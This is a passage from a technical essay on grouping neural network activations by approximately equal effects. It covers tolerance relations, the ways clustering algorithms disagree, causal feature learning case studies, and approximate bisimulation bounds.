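We can also ask when ε-similarity is transitive at every tolerance rather than at one. This happens exactly when d satisfies a stronger version of the triangle inequality,

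d(a, c) ≤ max(d(a, b), d(b, c)),

for all a, b and c. A metric with this property is an *ultrametric*. If the inequality holds and both distances on the right are at most ε, then so is d(a, c), which gives transitivity. For the converse, suppose that ε-similarity is transitive at every ε, and take any three activations. Set ε to the larger of d(a, b) and d(b, c). Then a is ε-similar to b, and b to c, so by transitivity d(a, c) ≤ ε, which is the inequality we wanted. (Strictly, d may be zero for two different activations, as it is for h₁ and h₂, but the proof does not depend on this.)

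Ordinary effect distances rarely have this property. If three activations give "Paris" three different probabilities in a two-token vocabulary, the total variation distance between the highest and the lowest is the sum of the other two distances, so it is larger than either. With two tokens, total variation is therefore an ultrametric only if the activations have at most two different effects. Larger vocabularies allow more than two, because effects need not lie along a single scale. Suppose three activations each give 0.9 to a different one of "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin", and 0.05 to each of the other two. All three distances are 0.85, so the inequality holds.

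Semmes shows how to construct an ultrametric from other distances. The new distance between two points is the infimum, over all chains connecting them, of the longest step in the chain. Under this distance, every pair in the running example is 0.04 apart, including a₁ and a₅. In the full activation space, every pair is at distance zero, because chains with arbitrarily small steps connect any two activations. The construction produces transitivity by discarding the differences in effect that the original distance was supposed to measure.

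Zhang and Zhu mention a related restriction in the study of computing processes. One can characterise an equivalence between states by showing that two states are equivalent exactly when they satisfy the same logical formulas. They report that this works for one notion of approximate equivalence if the metric is an ultrametric or the tolerance is zero, but not in general. We should expect this, because two states satisfy the same formulas when their sets of satisfied formulas are equal, and equality is transitive.

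### Tolerance spaces and their overlapping sets

We can also study the relation as it is, without repairing it. A *tolerance relation* is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive, and a *tolerance space* is a set with such a relation. The mathematician E. C. Zeeman introduced the term in 1962 in work on the brain and visual perception. *Tolerance spaces* (2012), a survey of the subject, traces the idea to Poincaré, whom Zeeman did not mention.

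Zeeman's subject was fairly close to neural network activations. *Some Problems in the Geometry of Visual Perception* (Roberts and Suppes, 1967) describes his model, in which a perceptual image is a function that gives the firing rate of every cell in the cortex. Roberts and Suppes wanted to explain how someone learns to recognise a straight line. They thought it unreasonable to require the same line to produce exactly the same firing pattern every time, so they required only that the patterns be within tolerance of one another.

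That tolerance compares the patterns themselves. *Tolerance Automata* (Arbib, 1967) also defines one that compares their consequences, and it is very close to ε-similarity. An automaton is an abstract machine that moves between internal states as it reads input and produces output. Given a tolerance on outputs, two internal states are within tolerance if they lead to outputs within tolerance for every input string up to a chosen length. The input strings correspond to the contexts in which an interpreter tests an activation.

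A tolerance relation does have a natural counterpart to equivalence classes. The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) defines a tolerance class as a maximal set of mutually similar objects: every two members are similar, and adding any further object would spoil this. For the running example at ε = 0.05, these sets are

{a₁, a₂}, {a₂, a₃}, {a₃, a₄} and {a₄, a₅}.

No other activation can be added to any of these sets. Adding a₃ to {a₁, a₂}, for instance, would put a₁ and a₃ in the same set. Together the sets include all five activations, but a₂, a₃ and a₄ are each in two sets. The sets therefore cannot serve as the values of a macro-variable, since a₂ would have two values at once.

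Overlap of this kind occurs exactly when transitivity fails. Suppose two different maximal sets share a member b. Some a in one set must be dissimilar to some c in the other, because otherwise we could merge the sets into a larger set of mutually similar members. But a is similar to b, and b to c, so the relation is not transitive. Conversely, if a is similar to b and b to c but a is not similar to c, then b belongs to two different maximal sets, one containing a and the other containing c.

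The sets also depend on the tolerance:

| Tolerance ε | Similar pairs | Maximal sets | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | 0 | Five sets of one | Yes |
| 0.04 to just below 0.08 | 4 | Four overlapping pairs | No |
| 0.08 to just below 0.12 | 7 | {a₁, a₂, a₃}, {a₂, a₃, a₄}, {a₃, a₄, a₅} | No |
| 0.12 to just below 0.16 | 9 | {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄}, {a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅} | No |
| 0.16 and above | 10 | One set of five | Yes |

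For these five activations, ε-similarity is transitive only when all of them are similar to each other or no two of them are. At every tolerance in between, the maximal sets overlap. If activations can give "Paris" any probability between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many maximal sets at ε = 0.05, one for each interval of width 0.05. Nearly every activation belongs to infinitely many of these sets.

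Rough set theory, the handbook's subject, keeps the overlapping sets and describes a target group by two approximations. In the example, the target could be every activation that gives "Paris" at least 0.57, which is {a₃, a₄, a₅}. The maximal sets that lie wholly inside the target cover a₃, a₄ and a₅, so these definitely belong to it. The maximal sets that share a member with the target also include {a₂, a₃}, so a₂ possibly belongs to it, and a₁ does not. This way of reasoning with a tolerance is consistent, but it gives a₂ an intermediate status rather than a class. To put every activation in exactly one class, an interpreter needs a further rule for dividing the overlaps, which ε-similarity does not supply.

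## How clustering algorithms turn near-equality into classes, and why they disagree

A clustering algorithm takes a set of items and the distances between them and returns a partition, so it can assign every activation to exactly one class even where ε-similarity is not transitive. But different algorithms divide overlapping groups of similar activations differently, and so does a single algorithm when its settings change.

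### The causal feature learning algorithm

Chalupka and colleagues defined causal classes by exact equality, so they needed a separate procedure for real measurements. In 2016 they published two versions of an algorithm called causal feature learning. Both start from a list of pairs (x, y), where x is a micro-state and y is the outcome that went with it, and both assign a class to every x and every y. The version that Chalupka and colleagues used on climate data has four steps:

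1. Train a model f to predict y from x with the smallest possible squared error. Such a model estimates the average outcome for each micro-state.
2. Cluster the predictions f(x). Micro-states whose predictions fall in the same cluster form one class.
3. Describe each outcome y by one number per class from step 2, namely the distance from y to its k-th nearest neighbour among the outcomes that went with that class. A short distance means that outcomes like y are common for that class.
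4. Cluster these descriptions. Outcomes in the same cluster form one class.

Step 2 compares average outcomes, but the definition of a causal class compares whole distributions. A wind pattern that always comes with a sea temperature of 20°C would be in the same class as one that comes with 15°C half the time and 25°C the other half. Chalupka and colleagues accept this because they think estimating a full distribution over high-dimensional outcomes is more likely to go wrong.

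With a language model, an experimenter can compute the next-token distribution F(h) directly, so step 1 is unnecessary. Steps 3 and 4 are also unnecessary if we leave the tokens ungrouped. Only step 2 remains, and it uses an unstated tolerance. The algorithm's only inputs are the data and "a clustering algorithm", so the user never specifies a tolerance ε. But the predictions are almost never identical, so step 2 has to treat some unequal predictions as equal. How unequal they may be depends on which clustering algorithm and how many classes the user chooses, and can differ from one class to the next.

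The other version, in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, comes closer to stating a tolerance. It estimates the distribution of outcomes for each micro-state, deliberately sorts the micro-states into too many clusters, and then merges clusters with "similar" effects. Chalupka and colleagues merged clusters in their experiment by thresholding the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they say merging by hand works best in practice because so few clusters are left. With either method, similarity between clusters need not be transitive.

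This difficulty did not arise in their test case, which simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images that contained a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Each kind of bar raised the probability of one neural response from 0 to 0.8, so the four true classes had very different effects, and the algorithm recovered them. The paper leaves open what happens when clusters combine micro-states from different true classes.

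### Many partitions of five activations

The running example shows how much the clustering step can matter. The activations a₁ to a₅ give "Paris" probabilities of 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66, so neighbours are 0.04 apart.

*Single linkage* puts two activations in the same class whenever an ε-chain joins them, so at ε = 0.05 it returns a single class. The *diameter* of that class (the largest distance between two of its members) is 0.16, more than three times the tolerance.

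We could instead require every class to have a diameter of at most 0.05. A class can then hold at most two activations, so we need at least three classes, and there are three ways to choose them. A third method divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of width 0.05 and puts activations that share a bin in the same class. The classes then depend on where the bins start.

| Rule | Classes |
|---|---|
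| Single linkage, ε = 0.05 | {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅} |
| Diameter at most 0.05, first way | {a₁, a₂}, {a₃}, {a₄, a₅} |
| Diameter at most 0.05, second way | {a₁}, {a₂, a₃}, {a₄, a₅} |
| Diameter at most 0.05, third way | {a₁, a₂}, {a₃, a₄}, {a₅} |
| Bins starting at 0.495 | {a₁, a₂}, {a₃}, {a₄}, {a₅} |
| Bins starting at 0.475 | {a₁}, {a₂}, {a₃, a₄}, {a₅} |
| Bins starting at 0.455 | {a₁}, {a₂}, {a₃}, {a₄}, {a₅} |

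All seven rows use the same effects and the same number, 0.05. Single linkage never separates two ε-similar activations, but it groups some that are not ε-similar. The other rules separate some activations that are ε-similar. Whether a₁ and a₂ have "the same" value of the macro-variable therefore depends only on the row.

Changing ε affects the rules differently:

| Tolerance ε | Classes under single linkage | Fewest classes with diameter at most ε | Ways to choose them |
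|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.04 to just below 0.08 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.08 to just below 0.12 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.12 to just below 0.16 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.16 and above | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some of the eight partitions in the fourth row are odd. For example, {a₁, a₃} and {a₂, a₄, a₅} separates a₂ from both of its neighbours. The two rules agree only in the first and last rows, where ε-similarity is transitive. They always agree when it is transitive, because every set of activations joined by chains then has a diameter of at most ε. The gap condition from the previous section is therefore enough to make these two rules agree. Even under that condition, the edge of a bin can split a very tight group.

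*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about grouping variables rather than states. It defines two rules, one of which lets groups overlap, shows that the rules group the same observed variables differently, and calls the choice of rule a modelling choice.

### Complete linkage and the order of the data

People who want compact classes often use *complete linkage*. It starts with each activation in its own class and repeatedly merges the two closest classes, where the distance between two classes is the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. If merging stops before that distance exceeds ε, any two activations in the same class are within ε of each other.

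In the running example, four pairs tie for the first merger. Merging a₁ with a₂ and then a₃ with a₄ leaves a₅ alone, while starting with a₂ and a₃ leaves a₁ alone. Standard implementations break ties by the order of the data. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, give a five-point example in which relabelling the points produces three different results.

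Merging all tied classes at once removes the dependence on order, but it makes complete linkage very sensitive to small changes. With only a₁, a₂ and a₃, the two neighbouring pairs tie, so all three activations merge at 0.04. If the probability that a₃ gives "Paris" rises from 0.58 to 0.581, the tie is broken, a₁ and a₂ merge first, and a₃ joins them only at 0.081. A change of 0.001 therefore roughly doubles the tolerance at which a₃ joins the class. Carlsson and Mémoli show that a jump of this kind occurs however small the change is, and that *average linkage*, which uses the average distance between the members of two classes, has the same defect.

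### When classes depend on which prompts we sample

*K-means* does not use a tolerance. The user chooses the number of classes, k, and the algorithm looks for the partition that minimizes the total squared distance from each member to its class average. With k = 2, two partitions of the running example tie with a total of 0.0040: {a₁, a₂} with {a₃, a₄, a₅}, and {a₁, a₂, a₃} with {a₄, a₅}.

Suppose we run two more prompts and both produce activations with the same effect as a₁. The total for the first partition rises to 0.0044 and the total for the second to 0.0059, so a₃ is grouped with a₄ and a₅. If the two new activations have the same effect as a₅ instead, a₃ is grouped with a₁ and a₂, even though the network and the effect of a₃ are the same in both cases.

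*DBSCAN*, another widely used algorithm, depends on sampling in a different way. It has two settings, a radius ε and a count called minPts. Schubert, Sander and colleagues explain in *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* (2017) that a point is a core point if at least minPts points, including itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other are in the same cluster. A non-core point within ε of a core point is a border point of that core point's cluster, and the remaining points are noise, in no cluster. They describe the procedure as the standard way to compute a transitive closure, except that only core points extend the chain. DBSCAN is therefore a version of single linkage that does not chain through sparse regions.

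With ε = 0.05 and minPts = 4, no activation in the running example has more than three activations within ε, counting itself, so all five are noise. If we add two activations with the same effect as a₁ and two with the same effect as a₅, then a₁, a₂, a₄ and a₅ become core points and form two clusters, with a₃ on the border of both. Adding one more activation with the same effect as a₃ makes a₃ a core point too, and everything merges into one cluster. Increasing the sample from five to ten activations, with the settings fixed, therefore changes the number of clusters from zero to two and then to one.

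Schubert and colleagues note that DBSCAN's density threshold is minPts/n for a sample of n points, so a fixed minPts becomes easier to reach as the sample grows. Raising minPts in proportion would correct for sample size but not for the choice of prompts. Exact effect equivalence, F(a) = F(b), doesn't depend on how many other activations resemble a. Density-based clusters may still help describe which effects are common in ordinary text, but that is a different question from which activations the network treats alike.

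The original DBSCAN algorithm assigns a border point such as a₃ to whichever cluster it finds first, so its result also depends on the order of the data. Schubert and colleagues call this situation rare and of little interest, and note that a successor, HDBSCAN*, has no border points. *AutoSCAN*, a proposed revision of DBSCAN, treats inconsistent labels in overlapping regions as one of DBSCAN's main weaknesses. The overlaps matter for near-equality of effects because they are exactly where ε-similarity fails to determine a class.

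### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A better algorithm might seem to be the solution. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering function, meaning a function that takes the distances between a finite set of points and returns a partition, can have three simple properties at once. Carlsson and Mémoli state them as follows:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition.
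- **Richness:** for every possible partition of the points, some choice of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** the partition does not change if distances within classes shrink or stay the same and distances between classes grow or stay the same.

To see why these three properties conflict, suppose a function has all of them on a set of at least two points. By richness, some distances d₁ put every point in its own class, and other distances d₂ put all the points in one class. If we multiply d₂ by a large enough number, every distance becomes at least as large as it is in d₁, and by scale invariance there is still only one class. But we can also get these enlarged distances from d₁ without shrinking any distance. Every distance in d₁ is between different classes, so by consistency each point stays in its own class, which is a contradiction.

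Three variants of single linkage each keep two of the properties and give up the third. With a fixed ε, single linkage is not scale invariant, since doubling every distance in the running example would split its one class into five. If it stops at a fixed number of classes, it loses richness. If ε is a fixed share of the largest distance, it violates consistency. For example, suppose the share is 0.3 and three activations give "Paris" probabilities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The tolerance is 0.09, so there are three classes. If the last probability rises to 0.90, no distance shrinks, but the tolerance rises to 0.12 and the first two activations merge.

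For effect distances, scale invariance seems the easiest property to give up, because total variation measures a difference in probability and its scale is meaningful. Single linkage with a fixed ε keeps the other two properties, but we must then choose ε, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing it.

### Recording every threshold in a hierarchy

*Hierarchical clustering* avoids this choice by returning a partition for every value of ε. These partitions are usually drawn as a tree called a dendrogram, in which the height of each branch point is the tolerance at which two classes merge. Cutting the tree at a height of 0.05 gives the classes for ε = 0.05, and a higher cut can only merge classes. For the four activations in the first section, h₁ and h₂ are together at height 0, as are h₃ and h₄, and the two pairs merge at 0.7. In the running example, single linkage merges all five activations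 at 0.04.

We can write the whole tree as a function u(a, b), the smallest tolerance at which a and b are in the same class. This function is an ultrametric. For single linkage, it is the ultrametric that Semmes constructs from the longest steps of chains.

Carlsson and Mémoli prove that if a method may return a hierarchy instead of one partition, three reasonable requirements leave exactly one method, which is single linkage:

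1. Two points on their own merge at the distance between them.
2. If a map sends one set of points to another without increasing any distance, then the images of two points merge no later than the points themselves did.
3. No two points merge at a height below the smallest distance in the set.

The proof compares an arbitrary method that meets the requirements with single linkage. If a chain with steps of at most r joins a to b, then by the first two requirements the two ends of each step merge by height r, so a and b do too. The method therefore merges points no later than single linkage does. If no such chain exists, collapsing each single-linkage class at tolerance r into one point increases no distance and leaves points that are all more than r apart. By the third requirement, none of these points merge by height r, so by the second requirement a and b don't either. This shows that the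 method also merges points no earlier than single linkage.

Single linkage is also stable. If no distance changes by more than η, no merging height changes by more than η, because the longest step in any chain changes by at most η. Carlsson and Mémoli extend this to sets with different numbers of points. However, the classes at a particular cut are not stable in this way. At ε = 0.04, the running example forms one class. If the probability that a₅ gives "Paris" rises by 0.001, its merging height rises only from 0.04 to 0.041, but a₅ is then in a class of its own at that tolerance.

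Single linkage has these guarantees, but it is prone to chaining. With a larger vocabulary, five activations can all be 0.04 apart from each other if each one moves 0.04 of probability to a different token. Single linkage gives them the same hierarchy as the running example, in which a₁ and a₅ are 0.16 apart. The tree shows the thresholds at which classes merge but not how wide each class is. Carlsson and Mémoli acknowledge that this is why practitioners often prefer average or complete linkage, even though those methods are unstable.

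More data won't remove the chaining. As the number of randomly sampled points grows, the single-linkage tree comes to depend only on which regions the points can come from and the gaps between them, not on how often points fall in each region. If all the possible effects form one connected region, a large enough sample will form one class at any fixed ε above zero, as the full activation space does.

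### The El Niño study

These choices also affected the main test of causal feature learning on real data. Chalupka and colleagues tested whether their algorithm would discover El Niño, a recurring warming of the eastern Pacific, and La Niña, its cold counterpart, without any information about when they had occurred. The data were 13,140 maps of east–west wind over the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014, each paired with a map of sea-surface temperature. Each map was a running weekly average on a grid of 9 by 55 points.

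The wind maps were the micro-states and the temperature maps were the outcomes. Nobody had intervened on the wind, so the resulting classes describe how wind and temperature vary together. The authors are cautious about causal conclusions for this reason and because sea temperature also affects the wind.

They asked for four classes of wind and four of temperature, a choice they call "rather arbitrary". In one temperature class, about 75% of the maps were more than 0.5°C above normal in the region that climate scientists use to identify El Niño. In another, about 85% were more than 0.5°C below normal, which indicates La Niña. The El Niño class occurred with only one of the four wind classes, unusually westerly wind near the equator, and accompanied it about a quarter of the time. The algorithm had therefore found a pattern that climate scientists already recognised. But the half-degree criterion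 used to check it also divides a continuous quantity by convention, and its definition has changed over the years.

To test the choice of four classes, they varied the number from 2 to 16. With two or three classes, the algorithm did not isolate El Niño and La Niña. With more than four, it still found them, and the share of maps meeting the criterion in the best-matching classes rose slowly. Their plots suggest that each of these classes was a strict subset of the one before, so adding classes trimmed the El Niño class instead of moving it elsewhere. This is good evidence that a core of El Niño maps belongs together whatever the number of classes, but it doesn't support any particular boundary, since maps near the edge left the class as the number increased.

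As a control, Chalupka and colleagues randomly reshuffled the maps in time, which destroyed any relation between wind and temperature, and asked for four classes again. The algorithm returned four wind classes with these probabilities for the four temperature classes:

| Wind class | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| W2 | 0.083 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| W3 | 0.084 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
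| W4 | 0.080 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The paper treats the four rows as equal and concludes that there is only one wind class. We know this is correct because of the reshuffling, but the rows are not exactly equal, and their entries alone would not be enough to establish it. Using the rounded entries, the total variation distance is 0.0055 between W3 and W2, 0.009 between W2 and W1, and 0.0075 between W1 and W4, but 0.017 between W3 and W4. At a tolerance of 0.01, each row in the chain W3, W2, W1, W4 is similar to the next, but W3 and W4 are not similar to each other.

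The design does not determine how many temperature classes there are. Two temperature classes should merge if they are equally probable under every wind class, and T3 and T4 nearly are. The authors write that the temperature variable has three or four states, "depending on whether .25 is close enough to .27". That difference of 0.02 is the same size as the one between 0.24 and 0.26 in the T3 column, which they disregard when they merge the wind classes. They can attribute the difference in the T3 column to noise because they know the correct wind classes, but the difference between T3 and T4 could be real.

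### Binning and approximate partitions in social science

*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) extends the theory to continuous outcomes such as income. It divides the outcome into intervals, or bins, and counts two micro-states as equivalent if they give every bin the same probability. The bins in the running example divide the probabilities instead. Binning the outcome reduces the number of probabilities that must match, but each must still match exactly. The relation therefore gives a true partition, although two micro-states with continuously varying effects will still almost never be equivalent.

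Huang and colleagues recognise that the exact partition may be trivial, with one class per micro-state, so they also state a theorem that approximate partitions always exist. They represent micro-states and outcomes as the points of a graph and connect each micro-state x to each outcome y with a line of weight P(y | x). They then apply a regularity lemma from graph theory, by which the points can be divided into cells of nearly equal size so that, for almost every pair of cells, the average weight between large parts of the two cells is within ε of the average between the whole cells. A part is large if it contains more than a fraction ε of its cell. The lemma requires a sufficiently large graph whose weights are spread fairly evenly, so it guarantees approximate partitions only under those conditions.

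The theorem guarantees that such a partition exists, but there are usually a great many. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two cells contain 1,000 activations each. Swapping one activation between them changes the average over any 100 or more members of a cell by at most 0.01. If the original partition met the condition with a little room to spare, the new one meets it too, and these two cells alone allow a million such swaps. Existence is also a weak requirement for a tolerance-based grouping, because putting every activation in its own class satisfies any limit on diameter.

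Huang and colleagues' first application uses data from the National Supported Work programme, an American job-training scheme that assigned participants at random. The micro-state consists of a person's age, years of education and whether they received the training, and the outcome is the change in their income. The team chose k-means over DBSCAN because it let them set the number of clusters, which made the results easier to visualise and understand.

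With two clusters, one contained mostly younger people who had received training and the other older people who had not. Average education was about the same in both. With three and four clusters, the algorithm divided most of the groups further and the clusters began to differ in education, but a cluster of mainly untrained people remained. An analyst who stopped at two clusters would have concluded that education was largely irrelevant to the classes.

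The cluster of untrained people survived every change in the number of clusters, but not a change in how income was measured. When the income changes were sorted into ten bins before running the algorithm, the two-cluster result was almost the same, but with four clusters no group consisted entirely of untrained people. Of the 13 bin counts tried, from 10 to 435, only 218 and 435 produced such a group. With 392 bins, trained people made up at least 32.7% of every cluster. The paper attributes the irregular pattern to randomness in the algorithm and suggests that more bins make the group more likely to appear. Two successes in 13 runs are weak evidence for a trend, and the failures between 262 and 392 bins show that the group depends on more than having enough bins.

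In a second application, some conclusions depended less than others on the number of classes. In an experiment with 3,347 people, researchers gave some a free subscription to the liberal *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times* and later measured participants' political views. Huang and colleagues estimated each newspaper's effect while controlling for a person's class, using 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 classes. The estimate for the *Post* stayed between −0.065 and −0.074, where negative means more liberal. The estimate for the *Times* was negative with six classes and positive with the other numbers, but it was always less than a quarter of its standard error, so its sign meant little.

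## What an approximate grouping still guarantees

When all members of a class have exactly the same effect, an experimenter can set the macro-variable to that class by writing in any member. If their effects differ by at most 0.05 in total variation, the choice of member changes the next-token distribution by at most 0.05. This guarantee holds for every partition whose classes have a diameter of at most 0.05, whichever one a clustering algorithm returns.

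However, this guarantee covers only one token. A language model generates many, each depending on the ones before, so small differences can build up. Researchers in software verification and reinforcement learning have worked out how fast this happens in systems that move from state to state.

### States that behave alike at every later step

A *labelled Markov chain* is a set of states, each with a label, together with the probability of moving from any state to any other. A language model generating text fits this description if a state is the text so far plus any patched activation, and its label is the latest token. An equivalence relation on the states is a *bisimulation* if any two related states have the same label and the same probability of moving into each equivalence class. Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them.

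Bisimilarity is stricter than F(a) = F(b). Two activations can give the same next-token distribution and still lead to different text afterward, because later positions can attend to the patched activation.

It is also just as fragile as exact effect equivalence. As Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, point out, an infinitesimal change in one probability can make two bisimilar states non-bisimilar. The best-known relaxation is the *ε-bisimulation*, a reflexive and symmetric relation R in which related states s and t have the same label and satisfy

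P(s moves into A) ≤ P(t moves into R(A)) + ε

for every set of states A. Here R(A) contains every state related to some member of A. In other words, t can imitate any move of s with a shortfall of at most ε, and the imitation may end in a state that is only related to the original destination. At ε = 0, this gives ordinary bisimilarity.

For ε above zero, ε-bisimilarity is not transitive. Spork and colleagues describe a chain of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ in which each state is ε-bisimilar to the next for ε = 1/n, but s₀ never moves to a certain state x, while sₙ always does. With ε = 0.05, this chain takes twenty steps. Tolerances add, so if s and t are related at ε₁, and t and u at ε₂, then s and u are related at ε₁ + ε₂.

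If s and t are ε-bisimilar, the probability of any event that depends only on the next k steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This is because we can run the two processes side by side so that they stay matched at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. Some chains reach this limit exactly, so no better general bound exists.

| Steps k | Largest difference at ε = 0.05 | Largest difference at ε = 0.001 |
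|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

A tolerance that looks strict for one token may therefore guarantee almost nothing about a long answer.

If the number of steps is unlimited, two ε-bisimilar states can have very different probabilities of reaching a goal, even when ε is tiny. Suppose one state repeats itself forever, and another does the same except that it moves to a goal state with probability ε at each step. The two are ε-bisimilar, but the first never reaches the goal and the second almost surely does. To avoid this, we can give a separate label to states from which the goal is unreachable, so that these two states are no longer related. For states that are still related, the difference in the probability of ever reaching the goal is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the process either reaches it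 or can no longer do so. With ε = 0.001 and an average of 200 steps, the difference is at most 0.2.

### Requiring a transitive relation

Verification engineers want classes so they can replace each one with a single state and check a smaller model. They can get classes by requiring an ε-bisimulation to be transitive. But Spork and colleagues show that there may be several such relations, with none that includes all the others. In their example, one valid relation groups only s with t, and another groups only t with u. No valid relation contains both pairs, because transitivity would then group s with u, which are too far apart.

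Exact bisimulation has no such conflict. The union of all bisimulations is itself a bisimulation, and it gives the coarsest valid partition.

Requiring transitivity can also separate states that behave identically. Suppose four states with the same label lead to "Paris" with these probabilities, and to "Rome" otherwise:

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

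State s moves to u₁ or u₄ with probability ½ each, and state t moves to u₂ or u₃ with probability ½ each. At ε = 0.05 we can put s and t in the same class by grouping u₁ with u₂ and u₃ with u₄, since both s and t then have a ½ chance of entering each group. This grouping puts u₂ and u₃ in different classes although they are exactly bisimilar.

Suppose we first merge u₂ and u₃ into a single state v. Now t always moves to v. We can group v with u₁ or u₄, but not both, because u₁ and u₄ are 0.08 apart. Either way, s enters v's class with probability ½ and t enters it with probability 1, so s and t can no longer be in the same class. Merging u₂ and u₃ is an exact simplification, but it changes which states count as approximately equivalent. Spork and colleagues prove that this can happen for transitive ε-bisimulation and for a stricter relation they introduce, but not for ordinary ε-bisimulation.

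Requiring transitivity also makes the computation harder. An algorithm can decide whether two states are ε-bisimilar in time polynomial in the number of states. Deciding whether some transitive ε-bisimulation relates them is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. Checking a proposed partition is still easy, so an interpreter with a candidate grouping can test it.

### Keeping the distance and dropping the classes

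Another option is to keep a number for each pair of states instead of sorting them into classes. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for *Markov decision processes*, which are Markov chains with actions and rewards. In each state s, an agent chooses an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and moves to a random next state. A reward received n steps later is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards.

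Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, discuss *bisimulation metrics*, which measure how far two states are from being bisimilar. A common form is

d(s, t) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ K(P(s, a), P(t, a)) },

where P(s, a) is the distribution over next states and K is the Kantorovich metric. To compute K, we picture each distribution as a pile of probability spread over the states, and find the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other when moving one unit from u to v costs d(u, v). The definition is circular, since d depends on K and K on d, but repeated updating from d = 0 converges to a solution when γ is below 1.

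The Kantorovich metric removes the anomaly with s and t. Here the distance between two u states is the difference in their probabilities of "Paris". Turning s's distribution into t's means moving ½ of the probability from u₁ to u₂ and ½ from u₄ to u₃. Each half moves a distance of 0.04, so K = 0.04. After we merge u₂ and u₃ into v, both halves move the same distance to v, and K is still 0.04.

Under these metrics, the values of two states also differ by at most the distance between them. Suppose our current value estimates satisfy this bound. After the next update, the estimates for states s and t differ by at most the difference in their immediate rewards plus γK, which is at most d(s, t). The bound therefore holds after every update, and also for the values the estimates converge to. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* proves a tighter bound with a metric that also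 accounts for the similarity of actions.

Ferns and colleagues note that the Kantorovich metric requires a lot of computation. A table of distances also poses a problem for an interpreter because it is not a macro-variable. We can use it to find that two activations are 0.04 apart, but it doesn't provide a short list of values for a high-level explanation to use.

### How much value merging can lose

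In reinforcement learning, researchers do merge states, and they ask how much reward an agent loses by planning in the smaller model. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, give a bound for merging states with similar optimal action values. The optimal action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A grouping qualifies if, for any two states in the same class, the values of every action differ by at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the best policy of the merged model loses at most

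2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy of the original.

The proof has three steps:

1. The merged model averages the members of each class, which changes an action value by at most ε. The error also carries over from the values of later states, discounted by γ each time, so its total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).
2. An agent may overrate one action by this amount and underrate another by the same amount. Its choice can therefore be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
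3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ once more.

For γ = 0.9 the bound is 2ε/0.01 = 200ε. The largest possible value of any state is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the bound is informative only for ε below 0.05:

| ε | Bound on the loss | Share of the largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100% |

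Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tested the method on five small problems with γ = 0.95, where the bound is 800ε and stops being informative at ε = 0.025. In two of them, a ten-state chain and a grid with mines, increasing ε reduced the number of states with little or no loss of value. In a third, where a taxi has to deliver passengers, performance held up until ε was about 0.025 and then collapsed. Abel and colleagues explain that merging had removed information the taxi needed to reach its goal, and it earned nothing without reaching it. In a fourth, which had 100 states with random transitions, no states merged at ε = 0 because no two had identical optimal action values. As ε rose, the number of states and the value both fell smoothly.

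They built their classes greedily, adding states one at a time wherever the criterion allowed. The resulting classes depended on the order of the states, so they randomised the order across trials. The bound holds for every order and for any weighting of a class's members in the average, although the weights can affect the actual loss. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, shows benefits from weighting states by how often a suitable policy visits them in the long run.

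Planning in the merged model is therefore safe, within the bound, even when the classes are arbitrary, and the diameter guarantee at the start of this section also holds for arbitrary classes. Neither result is evidence that one qualifying partition describes the system better than another.

### Why the measure of similarity matters

Computing optimal action values requires solving the original problem first, which defeats much of the purpose of merging. Abel and colleagues therefore also consider merging states whose rewards differ by at most ε and whose probabilities of moving into each class differ by at most ε. The bound for this criterion is much weaker, because small differences can add up over many classes:

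2ε(1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where N is the number of original states. With γ = 0.9 and 100 states it is about 180,000ε, so it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00006.

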